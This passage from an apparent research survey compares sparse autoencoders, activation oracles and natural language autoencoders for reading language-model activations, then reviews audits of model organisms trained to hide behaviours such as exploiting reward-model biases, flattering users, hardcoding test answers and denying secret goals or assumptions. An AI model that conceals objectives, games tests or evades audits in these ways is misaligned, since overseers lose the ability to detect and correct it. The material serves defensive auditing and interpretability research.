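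| What passes through | Typically a few dozen latents, each with an exact strength | Up to about 500 tokens of text |
| Available vocabulary | A list fixed by training | Anything the model can put into words |
| How the activation is rebuilt | A weighted sum of directions | A language model reads the text |
| Where the meaning comes from | Labels added afterwards | The text itself |

Text can express how concepts relate to each other. Suppose latents for "user", "nurse" and "patient" all fire. You can't tell from the list whether the user is the nurse or the patient, unless the dictionary also has a latent for one of these combinations. A short sentence can specify which. It can also name a London borough that has no latent, or mention deception in general even if the dictionary splits it into separate latents for forged signatures and exaggerated sales claims.

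One advantage of the list is that it gives each latent's strength as an exact number, whereas prose is a clumsy way to record dozens of quantities. Another is that each strength comes from one row of the encoder, so a researcher can work out why a latent fired. By contrast, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nobody can tell which part of an activation led the verbalizer to write a particular claim. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it may also draw conclusions that the target model never reached.

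In principle, a verbalizer could get a perfect score by copying the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent complete copying by including activations from contexts longer than the 500-token limit. Their NLAs sometimes quote the context, but quotes do not dominate the descriptions.

### What a description costs

Training an NLA takes much more compute than training an oracle. For Gemma 3 27B, the joint training phase took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each, or 576 GPU-hours, excluding the warm start. Joint training raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. According to Hugging Face's *NLA Models*, the released verbalizer for this model has 27 billion parameters and the reconstructor has 19 billion.

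*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that NLAs lose little FVE when applied to lightly fine-tuned versions of the model they were trained on, so researchers can reuse them to some extent.

An NLA can also serve as the starting point for an oracle, but this may not justify the extra compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained verbalizers to answer LatentQA questions, and all of them beat an oracle that started from plain Claude Opus 4.6. However, more reinforcement learning beforehand did not reliably help, and starting from a model trained to predict earlier tokens took less compute and was often about as good.

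Running an NLA is the bigger problem because it takes far more computation than running an SAE. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so an SAE encoder with 16,384 latents needs about 38 million multiplications per activation. The model itself needs roughly two billion per token, about one per parameter, so the SAE adds only about 2%. A verbalizer of the same size as the model needs about a trillion to write 500 tokens, more than 25,000 times as many as the SAE. The SAE can also process every token of a passage at once, while the verbalizer has to write each description one token at a time.

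Researchers can therefore run an SAE, but not an NLA, on every token of a large body of text. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. Someone has to choose which tokens to read in a long transcript, so part of the problem of knowing where to look returns.

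There are several ways to lower the cost:

- *Shorter descriptions.* In *nla explanations can be shortened without harming*, a small penalty on length made descriptions about 40% shorter and lowered FVE by only 0.015.
- *Fewer descriptions.* Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA that can describe the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations. Averaging helps with information that lasts for many tokens, but it dilutes anything present at only one.
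- *Better choice of tokens.* *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ranks tokens by signals inside the target model, such as disagreement between attention heads.

Even the 40% saving leaves a verbalizer thousands of times more expensive than an SAE.

### Describing a dictionary's directions

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines a decoder with an SAE dictionary to describe one latent at a time. It adds the latent's decoder direction to the vectors in a fixed prompt and trains the layers after that point to write a label. This replaces the usual method of running a model over a large body of text and summarising the passages on which the latent fires most strongly.

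The training data are 12,000–48,000 latents with existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring latents, after a language model has filtered out the poor ones. To test the result, a judge compares the new labels for other latents with those on Neuronpedia. With 12,000 training examples, the share that agreed was:

| Model | Earliest layer tested | Second | Third | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
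| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 19% | 9% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33% | 29% | 22% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 39% | 40% | 25% |

Quadrupling the training data raised the best result from 48% to 52%. Agreement was about 80% on well-labelled latents from the start of the dictionary, where Matryoshka training puts the more general ones.

Agreement with Neuronpedia labels is an imperfect measure, because the labels come from strongly activating passages and can be wrong. For example, they might miss the effects of absorption. The latent for "short" contained part of the "starts with S" direction, but someone labeling it from the passages on which it fired would only call it "short". A model that reads the direction itself could, in principle, detect the information about the first letter, but training it to reproduce labels like "short" does not teach it to mention it.

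SAEVerbalizer makes labelling more efficient, especially since a simple linear adapter lets it describe latents from other models. It does not help with concepts that have no latent or with the reconstruction error, because its only inputs are directions already in the dictionary.

### Answering through a sparse layer

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, put a dictionary between the activation and the decoder. For each token, an encoder scores 32,768 concepts and keeps the 16 with the highest scores:

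a′ = W₂ · TopK(W₁a + b)

Here *a* is the activation, and *W*₁, *W*₂ and *b* are learned. The decoder receives *a′* and a question, but not *a*. The encoder does not receive the question, so it has to pick concepts that are useful for many questions.

The encoder has almost the same form as a TopK SAE but is trained for a different goal. Huang and colleagues split passages of web text into three parts of 16 tokens each. The target model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the first two parts. The encoder compresses the activations from the middle part, and the decoder predicts the last part from the compressed activations. The encoder and decoder therefore learn to keep information that helps predict the coming text, even if it contributes little to the activation's variance. Afterwards, the researchers freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the target model assumes about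 its user.

The researchers had left questions about users' age and gender out of this training, but the system eventually answered them as well as a LatentQA decoder that received the full activations. Replacing the encoder with a frozen SAE encoder gave poor results. In another test, the researchers added a known concept's direction to the activations and looked for that concept in the labels of the 16 best-matching latents. The ordinary SAE returned more directly relevant labels in this test. SAE latents may therefore be more useful to a human reader even if they work less well as input to a decoder.

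The sparse layer makes the decoder's answers easier to check. Llama's refusals of harmful requests usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts. This supports the decoder's answers, but the same label also covers full stops and references to future events, and an active legal concept does not show that legal considerations caused the refusal.

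The sparse layer can also remove information that the decoder needs. Huang and colleagues tested whether the decoder could tell that a disguised prompt would lead Llama to give dangerous instructions. For one type of disguise, removing the sparse layer more than tripled the decoder's success rate, even though the decoder had never trained without it. The activations contained the information, but the 16 concepts per token left out too much of it.

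## Does reading the whole vector recover what the dictionary leaves out?

People who work with a dictionary see only its reconstruction of an activation. An activation decoder receives the whole vector, including the reconstruction error, which is what the dictionary missed. But its users have only the text it writes, and that text can omit concepts that are present in the vector.

In the earlier example of the token "short", a linear probe could detect from the activation that the word starts with S, but the dictionary's labels would give only "short". A decoder receives the whole activation, which encodes both the word and its first letter. Its description might include both or, like the dictionary's labels, only the word.

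An NLA also loses information when it turns a vector into text. At an FVE of 0.7, the vector rebuilt from the description fails to explain 30% of the original's variance, so an NLA has its own dark matter. FVE is only a rough measure of what the text contains, because the reconstructor is a language model and can fill in what the text omits. For example, if the description mentions only the word "short", the reconstructor can supply the "starts with S" direction that always comes with that word.

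Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the source text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents. An NLA that received the activations at 12 consecutive tokens reached about 0.8. A short quotation is therefore enough to get most of the NLA's score, without any interpretation of the activation.

### Two scores on different scales

The dictionaries compared earlier for Gemma 2 2B had an FVE of about 0.67, and NLAs reach 0.6–0.8. These scores aren't directly comparable, because only the NLA scores use activations scaled to length 1, and this scaling can change the FVE a lot. Suppose that the mean activation is zero and that one token in ten has an activation of length 10, which an SAE reconstructs perfectly. The other activations have length 1, and the SAE's squared error on each is 0.5. The average squared error is then 0.45 and the variance is 10.9,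 so the FVE is 0.96. Dividing each activation and its reconstruction by the activation's length leaves the average error at 0.45 but reduces the variance to 1, so the FVE falls to 0.55.

The large values that Delisle and Tan studied have a similar effect in real models. Delisle and Tan suggest removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards, which cut the error in the rest of the activation by up to 33.9%. For models with these large values, a fair comparison with an NLA should probably use an SAE trained this way.

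There seem to be no published scores for an SAE and an NLA on the same unit-length activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one of each at the same layer of the same model, but used them to compare success in an audit. Even with matched scores, the methods would still differ because an SAE must specify its coefficients exactly, while an NLA can rely on what its reconstructor has already learned.

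### Naming the general and the specific together

An SAE becomes less sparse when a general latent fires alongside a specific one. Prose has no sparsity penalty, so a description can include both facts, that the word is "short" and that it starts with S, with a few more tokens.

When a feature is absorbed, a decoder gains little from receiving the reconstruction error. The latent for "short" supplies much of the "starts with S" direction, so the SAE's reconstruction still contains it. The list of labels omits "starts with S", but this doesn't affect a decoder, which doesn't use the list.

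However, an NLA's training gives it a different reason to leave out general concepts. Suppose a description already names a specific concept. In a share *q* of such cases, the activation also contains a general concept's direction with strength *a*, and in the rest it does not. If the description leaves the general concept out, the reconstructor does best by always adding *qa* of its direction, and the average squared error is

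a²q(1 − q)

Stating whether the general concept is present can remove at most this much error. With *a* = 1:

| Specific concept | General concept | *q* | Most that a mention can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| "short" | starts with S | 1 | 0 |
| A usual but not certain companion | | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Forged signature, half from fraudsters and half from forensic handbooks | deception | 0.5 | 0.25 |

An NLA therefore gains nothing by stating that "short" starts with S. Leaving this out resembles absorption but does less harm, because anyone who reads "short" can work out the first letter. An NLA gains most from mentioning a general concept when it cannot be inferred from the specific one, and those are the cases where an investigator needs the mention.

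Information in the vector still has to compete for space in the description. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* added the same irrelevant remark about Carthage to every description in the warm start. Within 100 iterations, or 12% of the reinforcement learning, the remark had disappeared from all the verbalizer's descriptions. The paper suggests this happened because the remark used up part of a 150-token limit without helping reconstruction. A true remark that applied equally to every activation would be just as useless to the reconstructor.

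Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a real example of a general concept missing from a dictionary. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model's training text included documents about a fictional Oxford study of these biases. An SAE trained on generic text had latents for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general. An NLA trained at the same layer, also on generic text, wrote about reward-model bias and sometimes named the Oxford study.

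This is the closest thing to a direct comparison on splitting, and it favours the NLA. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so some of its text could have come from knowledge of the study in its own weights. The result also depended on the layer. NLAs trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often described particular biases but did not mention reward models, much like the dictionary.

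A researcher can ask an activation oracle for a word's first letter. A correct answer would be weak evidence that the oracle read the letter directly from the activation, because it could recover the word "short" and spell it. A better test would be to remove the "starts with S" component from the activation and ask again. If the oracle still answered S, it would have worked out the letter from the word.

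### Concepts with no latent

A decoder can name a London borough even if the dictionary has no latent for it, but it may give the wrong name. A related method shows that much can go wrong at this step.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, read an activation in two stages. They first propose candidate phrases, using the prompt and single words read from the activation, and then derive a vector for each phrase and score it against the activation. They tested the method on 2,400 fill-in-the-blank sentences that each require an unstated concept. For example, to complete a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, a model should think of "black hole" before it answers "event horizon".

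When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, it ranked in the top ten for 80–99% of sentences, depending on the model. When the method had to propose the phrase itself, the share fell to 23–62%. So the method often failed to propose a phrase that matched the activation well. An NLA writes its description in one pass, without separate steps for proposing and ranking, so a concept could be missing from the text either because the activation matched it poorly or because the NLA failed to propose it.

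### Information that is not linear

If a model represents temperature along a line, a dictionary has to split "extreme temperature" into heat and cold. A decoder passes the activation through many nonlinear layers, so it could produce the same phrase for both ends of the line. It might also read features that are packed too tightly for any linear readout.

So far this is only a possibility. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention access to nonlinear information as a potential advantage but do not test it. They also point out that NLAs show what an activation encodes, but not how the model arranges its representations. For example, a description could correctly identify an activation as representing Tuesday without showing that the model arranges the days of the week in a circle.

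### Agreement with the dictionary

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether SAE latents supported the claims in their NLAs' descriptions. They generally found strong agreement but had trouble measuring it precisely, because the claims were often more specific than the broad concepts latents represent.

This is evidence that the descriptions are not simply made up, but it can't show that they recover what the dictionary loses. If a description correctly named something present only in the reconstruction error, no latent would support the claim, and the check would count it as a disagreement. False claims can also pass the check. For example, a latent for Korean history fits a description of Korean court records even if the description names a king who does not appear in the text. The same study found that descriptions made false claims about the text at a substantial rate while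 their support from SAE latents stayed high.

Prose should improve on a dictionary most clearly in specific details, but training does little to make those details accurate. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested one released NLA using its own reconstructor. For each of 40 conversations, the reconstructor turned the NLA's description of the activation, and its descriptions of eight other activations, into vectors. The correct description gave the closer match to the original activation in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then made a single claim in a description false. The unaltered description gave the closer match only 60.2% of the time in 35 comparisons, about one and a half standard errors above chance.

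The test treats the NLA's original description as true, but that description may contain false claims, so the real ability to separate true from false could be somewhat better than the test shows. Rewording a description without changing its meaning had little effect, which suggests that the problem is not caused by the two halves of the NLA passing information through word choice rather than meaning.

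### Things the model does not report when asked

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLA descriptions contain information that the target model, Qwen3-8B, fails to give when asked. They collected blog posts by people of different ages, prose from three historical periods and English essays by speakers of nine native languages, and removed any document that gave away the answer. They asked Qwen to identify the age group, period or native language from the text, using 32 versions of the question. Then they asked again, but replaced the text with NLA descriptions of activations from four to eight random points in it.

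Qwen did better with the descriptions on almost every version of the question, so its activations evidently held clues about authors that it used poorly when reading the text directly. Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen was with or without the descriptions. The clues were therefore in the text, and an auditor with a model that capable would not have needed the NLA. The tests did not include an SAE, and a dictionary might also have captured the same attributes.

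Other tests used models trained to keep a secret word. The standard NLA was trained on layer 24, but for six of the words it revealed the secret more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer. It also described a concept injected at layer 12 better when it read layer 12 or 18. An NLA that received 28 layers at once picked up more of this early information. The whole vector at one layer contains only part of what the model computes, so an NLA or SAE that reads a single layer misses the rest.

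To test pooling on information that lasts for many tokens, the researchers gave Qwen clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken. They kept the cases where it reliably made up a result without admitting it. Averaging the activations over more tokens made the descriptions more likely to indicate a fabrication, until the window became wider than the invented passage. With the secret words, averaging only made the results worse, because descriptions mentioned the word mostly at the start of the model's turn. No single window suits both cases, so an auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't choose the right one in advance.

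For the last 50 training iterations, the researchers rewarded the NLA for claims that a judge could verify from the text and penalised it for false ones. This made the verifiable claims considerably more accurate, but the NLA became worse at reporting injected concepts. When they applied a similar reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For example, one source text announced a Korean language programme's event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola, while the NLA rewarded throughout training described an academic event involving Korean language or culture. The vaguer description contains fewer errors, but it gives little more information than a broad SAE latent would.

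### Better reconstruction, less useful text

Every test that Bazzani and Mossing followed through training improved during the first 100 iterations. After that, the results diverged, even though reconstruction kept getting better. They averaged the scores over 12 training runs and suggest a different explanation for each pattern:

| What the description should reveal | After iteration 100 | Suggested explanation |
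|---|---|---|
| A secret word or an injected concept | Kept improving for most of training | Training rewards the information, but the NLA is still learning to report it |
| How the model solved a maths problem, or a text's historical period | Declined | The activation contains the information, but other text helps reconstruction more |
| Whether a misleading hint changed an answer, or a blogger's age | Stayed roughly flat | The activation may contain little more to report |

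The second row is the most worrying for discovery. A mathematical method may be important for understanding how the model reached an answer, yet contribute little to the length of the activation vector. In an NLA, a quotation from the context can displace the method because the quotation helps rebuild more of the vector. The SAE loss had the same weakness in the first section's worked example, where the SAE dropped d₃.

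The third row depends on a harder question because the description had to reveal whether a hint had caused Qwen's answer, and an activation may not record what the model would have done without the hint. To create the hint, Bazzani and Mossing marked the correct option in 30 multiple-choice questions and then marked a wrong option in the last one. They removed the mark to see whether Qwen's wrong answer changed.

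A higher FVE does not guarantee a better NLA. For some purposes, an earlier checkpoint with a lower FVE would be better, and the only way to find out which one is to test the checkpoints on known facts.

### Oracles that lose one word

Training a decoder on the very model under investigation seems sensible, since the decoder can adapt to that model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can backfire. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained activation oracles on these models and on the original Qwen, and asked each oracle for the secret:

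| Model that supplied the oracle's training activations | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for the models trained only on the word game. Models trained to refuse questions about the secret were harder for every oracle, and the differences were smaller.

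The loss was largely specific to the word. When one model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. The oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse.

The oracle's activations still contained the missing word, but the oracle had learned not to output it. Bersia and Gaintseva trained a probe on the oracle's late-layer activations, and it identified the secret word far more often than chance, even though the oracle's output layer often ranked that word poorly. When they removed the changes that training had made to layers 18–23, the word's probability recovered more than when they did the same for other layers.

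A likely reason is that the secret was present throughout training but did not help answer the training questions, so the oracle learned to ignore it. The experiments cover only five words and one base model, and a secret word is simpler than a hidden goal. Still, the finding suggests using a decoder trained on the model before it acquired the behaviour being studied, if one exists. This looks feasible for NLAs, which lost little FVE on fine-tuned models in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*.

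An NLA's loss could produce a similar blind spot. If a hidden goal adds the same direction to every activation, then *q* is 1 in the formula above, and mentioning the goal does not reduce the loss because the reconstructor can add the direction through its fixed offset. FVE would not reveal the omission, because it compares the reconstruction with the mean activation, which already includes the direction.

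This problem does not appear to have occurred with the Claude model with reward-model biases, since mentions of those biases generally became more common as NLA training went on. But the mentions appeared most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn. A concept that is stronger at some tokens than others still helps reconstruction, so this case does not rule out a blind spot for a goal that is equally strong at every token.

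### Information that cannot be put into words

A decoder might also miss information that a language model cannot put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behavior. The model may be unable to name the trigger even when other techniques can detect it. They are unsure whether an NLA would reveal such information, but they report that this has not been an obstacle in their audits so far.

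*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* studies a related limit on what a model can report about itself without special training. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers found the direction that, averaged over a thousand prompts, most directly increases the model's chance of producing that word then or later. They approximated each activation with a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, and the approximation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

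The swapping experiment described earlier showed that this small part largely controls what the model reports. Swapping the other 90% or more had only a slight effect, which disappeared when the researchers also held the relevant word directions at their normal values. The rest seems to influence reports only after later layers convert some of it into word directions.

A model can also use a property without putting it into this form. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a passage that broke off where the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it supplied an adjective, but "adjective" was not among the top words they could read from its activations. When they asked for the part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared while the model was reading the same passage. First letters may behave similarly. The prompts that exposed absorption asked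 for the first letter, whereas most text does not require a model to name it.

These results do not establish the most that a trained decoder can recover. An NLA's FVE of 0.6–0.8 is far above 10%, but some of the difference comes from what the reconstructor fills in, so it does not measure how much more the text expresses. The tests with blog posts and essays are better evidence that training helps, because the descriptions revealed attributes that Qwen reported poorly. Nobody seems to have run this kind of test on a backdoor trigger that a probe or a dictionary can detect.

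### Separating the reconstruction from the error

No published experiment appears to give a decoder the SAE's reconstruction and its error separately, so how much a decoder gains from the error has not been measured directly. The closest work uses single latents. Meng and colleagues trained a model to describe SAE decoder directions one at a time. In preliminary experiments, Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle on about 45,000 well-labelled latents. It became better at describing latents but did not beat the usual method, in which a language model reads the passages where a latent fires. The data had limited benefit for other tasks, so they left them out of the final training.

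Huang and colleagues came closer. When they removed their sparse layer, their decoder became much better at detecting one type of disguised prompt. But their encoder was not an ordinary SAE, and they did not decode the part it discarded.

The missing experiment could use labelled concepts, such as London boroughs and harmful intent. Comparing probes trained on the original activations with probes trained on the reconstructions would show which concepts the dictionary loses. Harmful intent is a good candidate because Smith and colleagues' probe did worse on reconstructions of unfamiliar data. The decoder would then describe three versions of each activation: the original, the reconstruction alone, and the reconstruction plus an error of the same length from an unrelated token. A grader who did not know which version was being described would check whether each description contained the concept.

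| Original | Reconstruction | Reconstruction with another token's error | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The dictionary kept the concept, and only its labels hid it |
| Yes | No | No | The decoder used information in the error |
| Yes | No | Yes | The reconstruction contained the concept but was too unlike a real activation for the decoder to read |
| No | No | No | The decoder did not express the concept, even if a probe could find it |

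The third version is included because decoders are trained only on real activations. A decoder might perform poorly on a reconstruction just because it is unusually clean, and adding an unrelated error would partly correct for that.

If the researchers ask an oracle about the first letter of "short", the first row is the most likely result, because the reconstruction contains both the word and much of the letter's direction. The result for a borough with no latent is harder to predict. It should be the first row if a combination of other latents preserves the borough, and the second row if not.

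Giving a decoder the error alone would be simpler, but the results would be harder to interpret. In the first section's worked example, the activation has a length of about 3.7 and the error a length of 1. A decoder that rescales every input to the same length would therefore receive the error at nearly four times its proper strength. The error would also lack the parts that all activations share. A decoder trained on errors could avoid these problems but would require another training run. The three-version experiment needs no new decoder. Gemma 3 27B has labelled public SAEs and a released NLA, though the SAE and NLA would have to read the same layer.

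## Which method finds more in audits of models with hidden behaviours?

Nobody has run that experiment, but researchers have tested whether SAEs and decoders help an investigator find a behaviour that a model has learned to conceal. Most of these audits use a model organism, which is a model that researchers train to have a known hidden behaviour so that they can check the investigator's answer. Many also include an investigator who can only talk to the model, to test whether access to its internals helps.

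### The audits of 2025

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, created the Claude Haiku 3.5 model with reward-model biases from the previous section. Its hidden objective is to do whatever it believes reward models score highly, even when it knows users would not want it. They first trained the model on documents about the invented Oxford study, which lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, like a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others could hurt someone, like a reluctance to tell users to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

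Four teams of researchers audited the model without knowing its objective. Three of them found the objective using techniques that included SAEs, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and analysis of the training data.

Later that year, Bricken, Wang and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agent could succeed with an SAE trained on the organism's training data, but failed with one trained on text that lacked the planted documents. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a search engine for incriminating text. A dictionary can also lack a latent for a concept that is rare in its training data, as with the London boroughs, or for one that the model learned by combining information from many documents. Both problems would make SAEs less useful in real audits, where the incriminating text may be extremely rare or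 may not exist.

### An SAE and an NLA on the same organism

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with an SAE and an NLA, both trained only on generic text. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original audit. It could prompt the organism and, depending on the condition, search the training data or use the SAE or the NLA. It had to report the root cause of the organism's behaviour and as many of the resulting habits as it could find.

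A report succeeded if it established that the organism has learned about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. It could do this by naming the Oxford study, or by presenting training data that describes the biases or internal evidence that the organism labels its own behaviour as an example of them. A list of odd behaviours was not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until its grades matched their own on 22 reports.

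| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Won 12–15% of the time, compared with under 3% without it | No reliable gain |
| All of it | Won more often | No reliable gain |
| Only the first stage, with the planted documents | No gain | No reliable gain |

The percentages come from Anthropic's post about the method. In a typical successful audit without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and ran the NLA over the response. Some of the descriptions attributed the chocolate to known reward-model biases. The SAE gave the agent latents only for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, and none that linked them.

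The last row of the table shows how much simpler methods can do. Given all the training data, the agent assumed the fault came from the later stages and mostly searched there. Given only the first stage's data, it searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, so it hardly needed the NLA.

A success rate of 12–15% is low, but auditors can repeat an audit. At 13% per run, ten runs have a 75% chance of producing at least one correct report, compared with 26% at 3% per run. Someone would still have to pick out a correct report from the ten.

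### Was the comparison fair?

The verbalizer began as a copy of the organism, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that NLA training drew out information about the Oxford study that was already in the organism's weights. Starting from those weights is a legitimate advantage over the SAE, since anyone auditing their own model can do the same, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the NLA decoded the concept from the activations.

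A good control would be an NLA that starts from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 and reads the organism's activations. It might do worse because it was not trained on the Oxford study, but it might also do better, since Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles were worse at naming a secret word when they had been trained on a model with that secret.

The researchers also chose the layer using prior knowledge of the hidden behaviour. Earlier work had found a latent for reward-model bias just before the middle of the model, so they trained both tools there. At the later layer they used for their general evaluations of NLAs, reward models did not appear in the NLA's descriptions, so an auditor would probably have had much the same trouble with the NLA as with the SAE.

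The grading rule favoured whichever tool could name the unifying concept. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual habits that the agent found, which was the other half of the task. Its advantage was in connecting the habits to a common cause, which matters more for understanding a model than for listing what needs fixing. These results also come from only one model organism with one hidden motive.

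### Fifty-six organisms

In a broader test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, two models learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Within each pair, one model was trained on examples of not confessing, and the other with KTO, a method that also penalises confessions.

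The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and set its system prompt, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. This is a more lenient test than the one in the NLA study. Each success rate below covers all 56 models, with 16 audits of each:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
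|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with prompts from the auditor | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text without chat formatting. In prefilling, someone else writes the first words of the model's reply. The three best tools don't use activations, and they worked well only when another language model wrote a varied set of prompts and ran them all for the auditor.

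One model organism gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. An auditor has little reason to claim to work there in ordinary chat, and tools that used activations didn't help. But when the organism was made to write the user's messages, it wrote messages from users at Anthropic. The auditor followed this up and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on the version of the model.

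Activation oracles beat the chat-only auditor on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The value of tools that use activations depended on how the model was trained. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on the equivalent models trained on conversations, and they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models trained with KTO.

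SAEs did help with one model, which had learned scepticism about AI regulation from documents and had received the weaker training against confession. Using chat alone, the auditor identified the scepticism in only 1 of 16 audits. With an SAE, the auditor saw latents for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, and in 15 with generated prompts for prefilling or text completion.

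AuditBench's comparison of dictionaries and decoders is confounded because the SAE read layer 50, the oracle read layer 40, and each had its own filtering. Both read activations from 50 generic prompts, which may not trigger behaviours that appear only in special circumstances. The benchmark did not include NLAs. Still, the results give an auditor little reason to start with activations when prompting is available.

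### Evidence that the auditor does not use

Several tools gave the auditor relevant evidence without improving its success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and find several causes.

The auditor never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. When it could prefill the model's response, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have produced anyway. Generated prompts helped so much because they made up for the auditor's poor use of these tools.

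Other tools distracted the auditor. After reading summaries of Petri's transcripts, it tested the model about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of the audits it used those tests to check ideas taken from Petri. Steering towards honesty made models report faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

The auditor also had trouble turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One organism cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test answers. The SAE returned a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the label described a context in which the behaviour occurs, so the auditor still had to work out what the behaviour was. It asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for hardcoded answers.

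A decoder could in principle describe the behaviour directly, as the NLA did for reward-model bias. But an auditor can still misinterpret a plain description. Petri's summaries of another model organism clearly described its growing enthusiasm during a conversation, and the auditor mistook this for sycophancy. A more capable auditor might make better use of all these tools, so the gap partly reflects the choice of Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor.

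### Secret words and hidden assumptions

Cywiński and colleagues built models with narrower secrets in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B each give hints about a secret word without saying it. Other versions assume that the user is male or female and deny making that assumption when asked. A version of Llama 3.3 70B follows base64-encoded instructions in the prompt without revealing them.

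Among the activation-based methods Cywiński and colleagues tested, the logit lens worked best for the secret words and the base64 instructions, and SAEs worked best for the user's gender. Karvonen and colleagues then tested their activation oracle, which beat these methods on all three tasks. It named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method, and identified the base64 instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It also needed only one question per task, while the earlier methods used hand-tuned pipelines of up to four steps.

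The best method that did not use activations had the model complete a user message that began with words such as "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat it on two of the three tasks. The oracle's advantage over prompting was therefore less consistent than its advantage over other methods that read activations.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to give risky advice on finance, extreme sports or medicine, mixed with ordinary chat. They gave the oracle the difference between each model's activations before and after this training. The oracle identified the subject of the bad advice about as well as an earlier method that needed its steering strength tuned for each model. Both methods did slightly better than auditors without access to activations.

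*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) compares an SAE and an activation oracle with a much simpler method, which uses a store of 26 million activations, each with its surrounding text. To interpret a new activation, a language model looks up the most similar stored activations, reads their text and guesses what they have in common. It can then subtract that concept from the activation and search again. For the secret words, it searched only once.

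| Task on Gemma 2 9B | SAE | Activation oracle | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 51% | 80% | 73% |
| User's gender | 72% | 91% | 94% |
| Telling a named concept from close alternatives (AUC) | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The oracle's 80% is not comparable with the 21% above. Balasubramanian and Feizi read the token that opens the assistant's turn, where the secret is easiest to find, and also counted closely related words as correct. Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracle the activations for the whole prompt. Such a large difference is a reason to be careful when comparing methods across papers.

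The SAE's 72% also depended on the researchers first discarding every latent whose label did not mention gender. Without this step, the SAE did no better than chance. An auditor who did not already suspect an assumption about gender could not have done the same.

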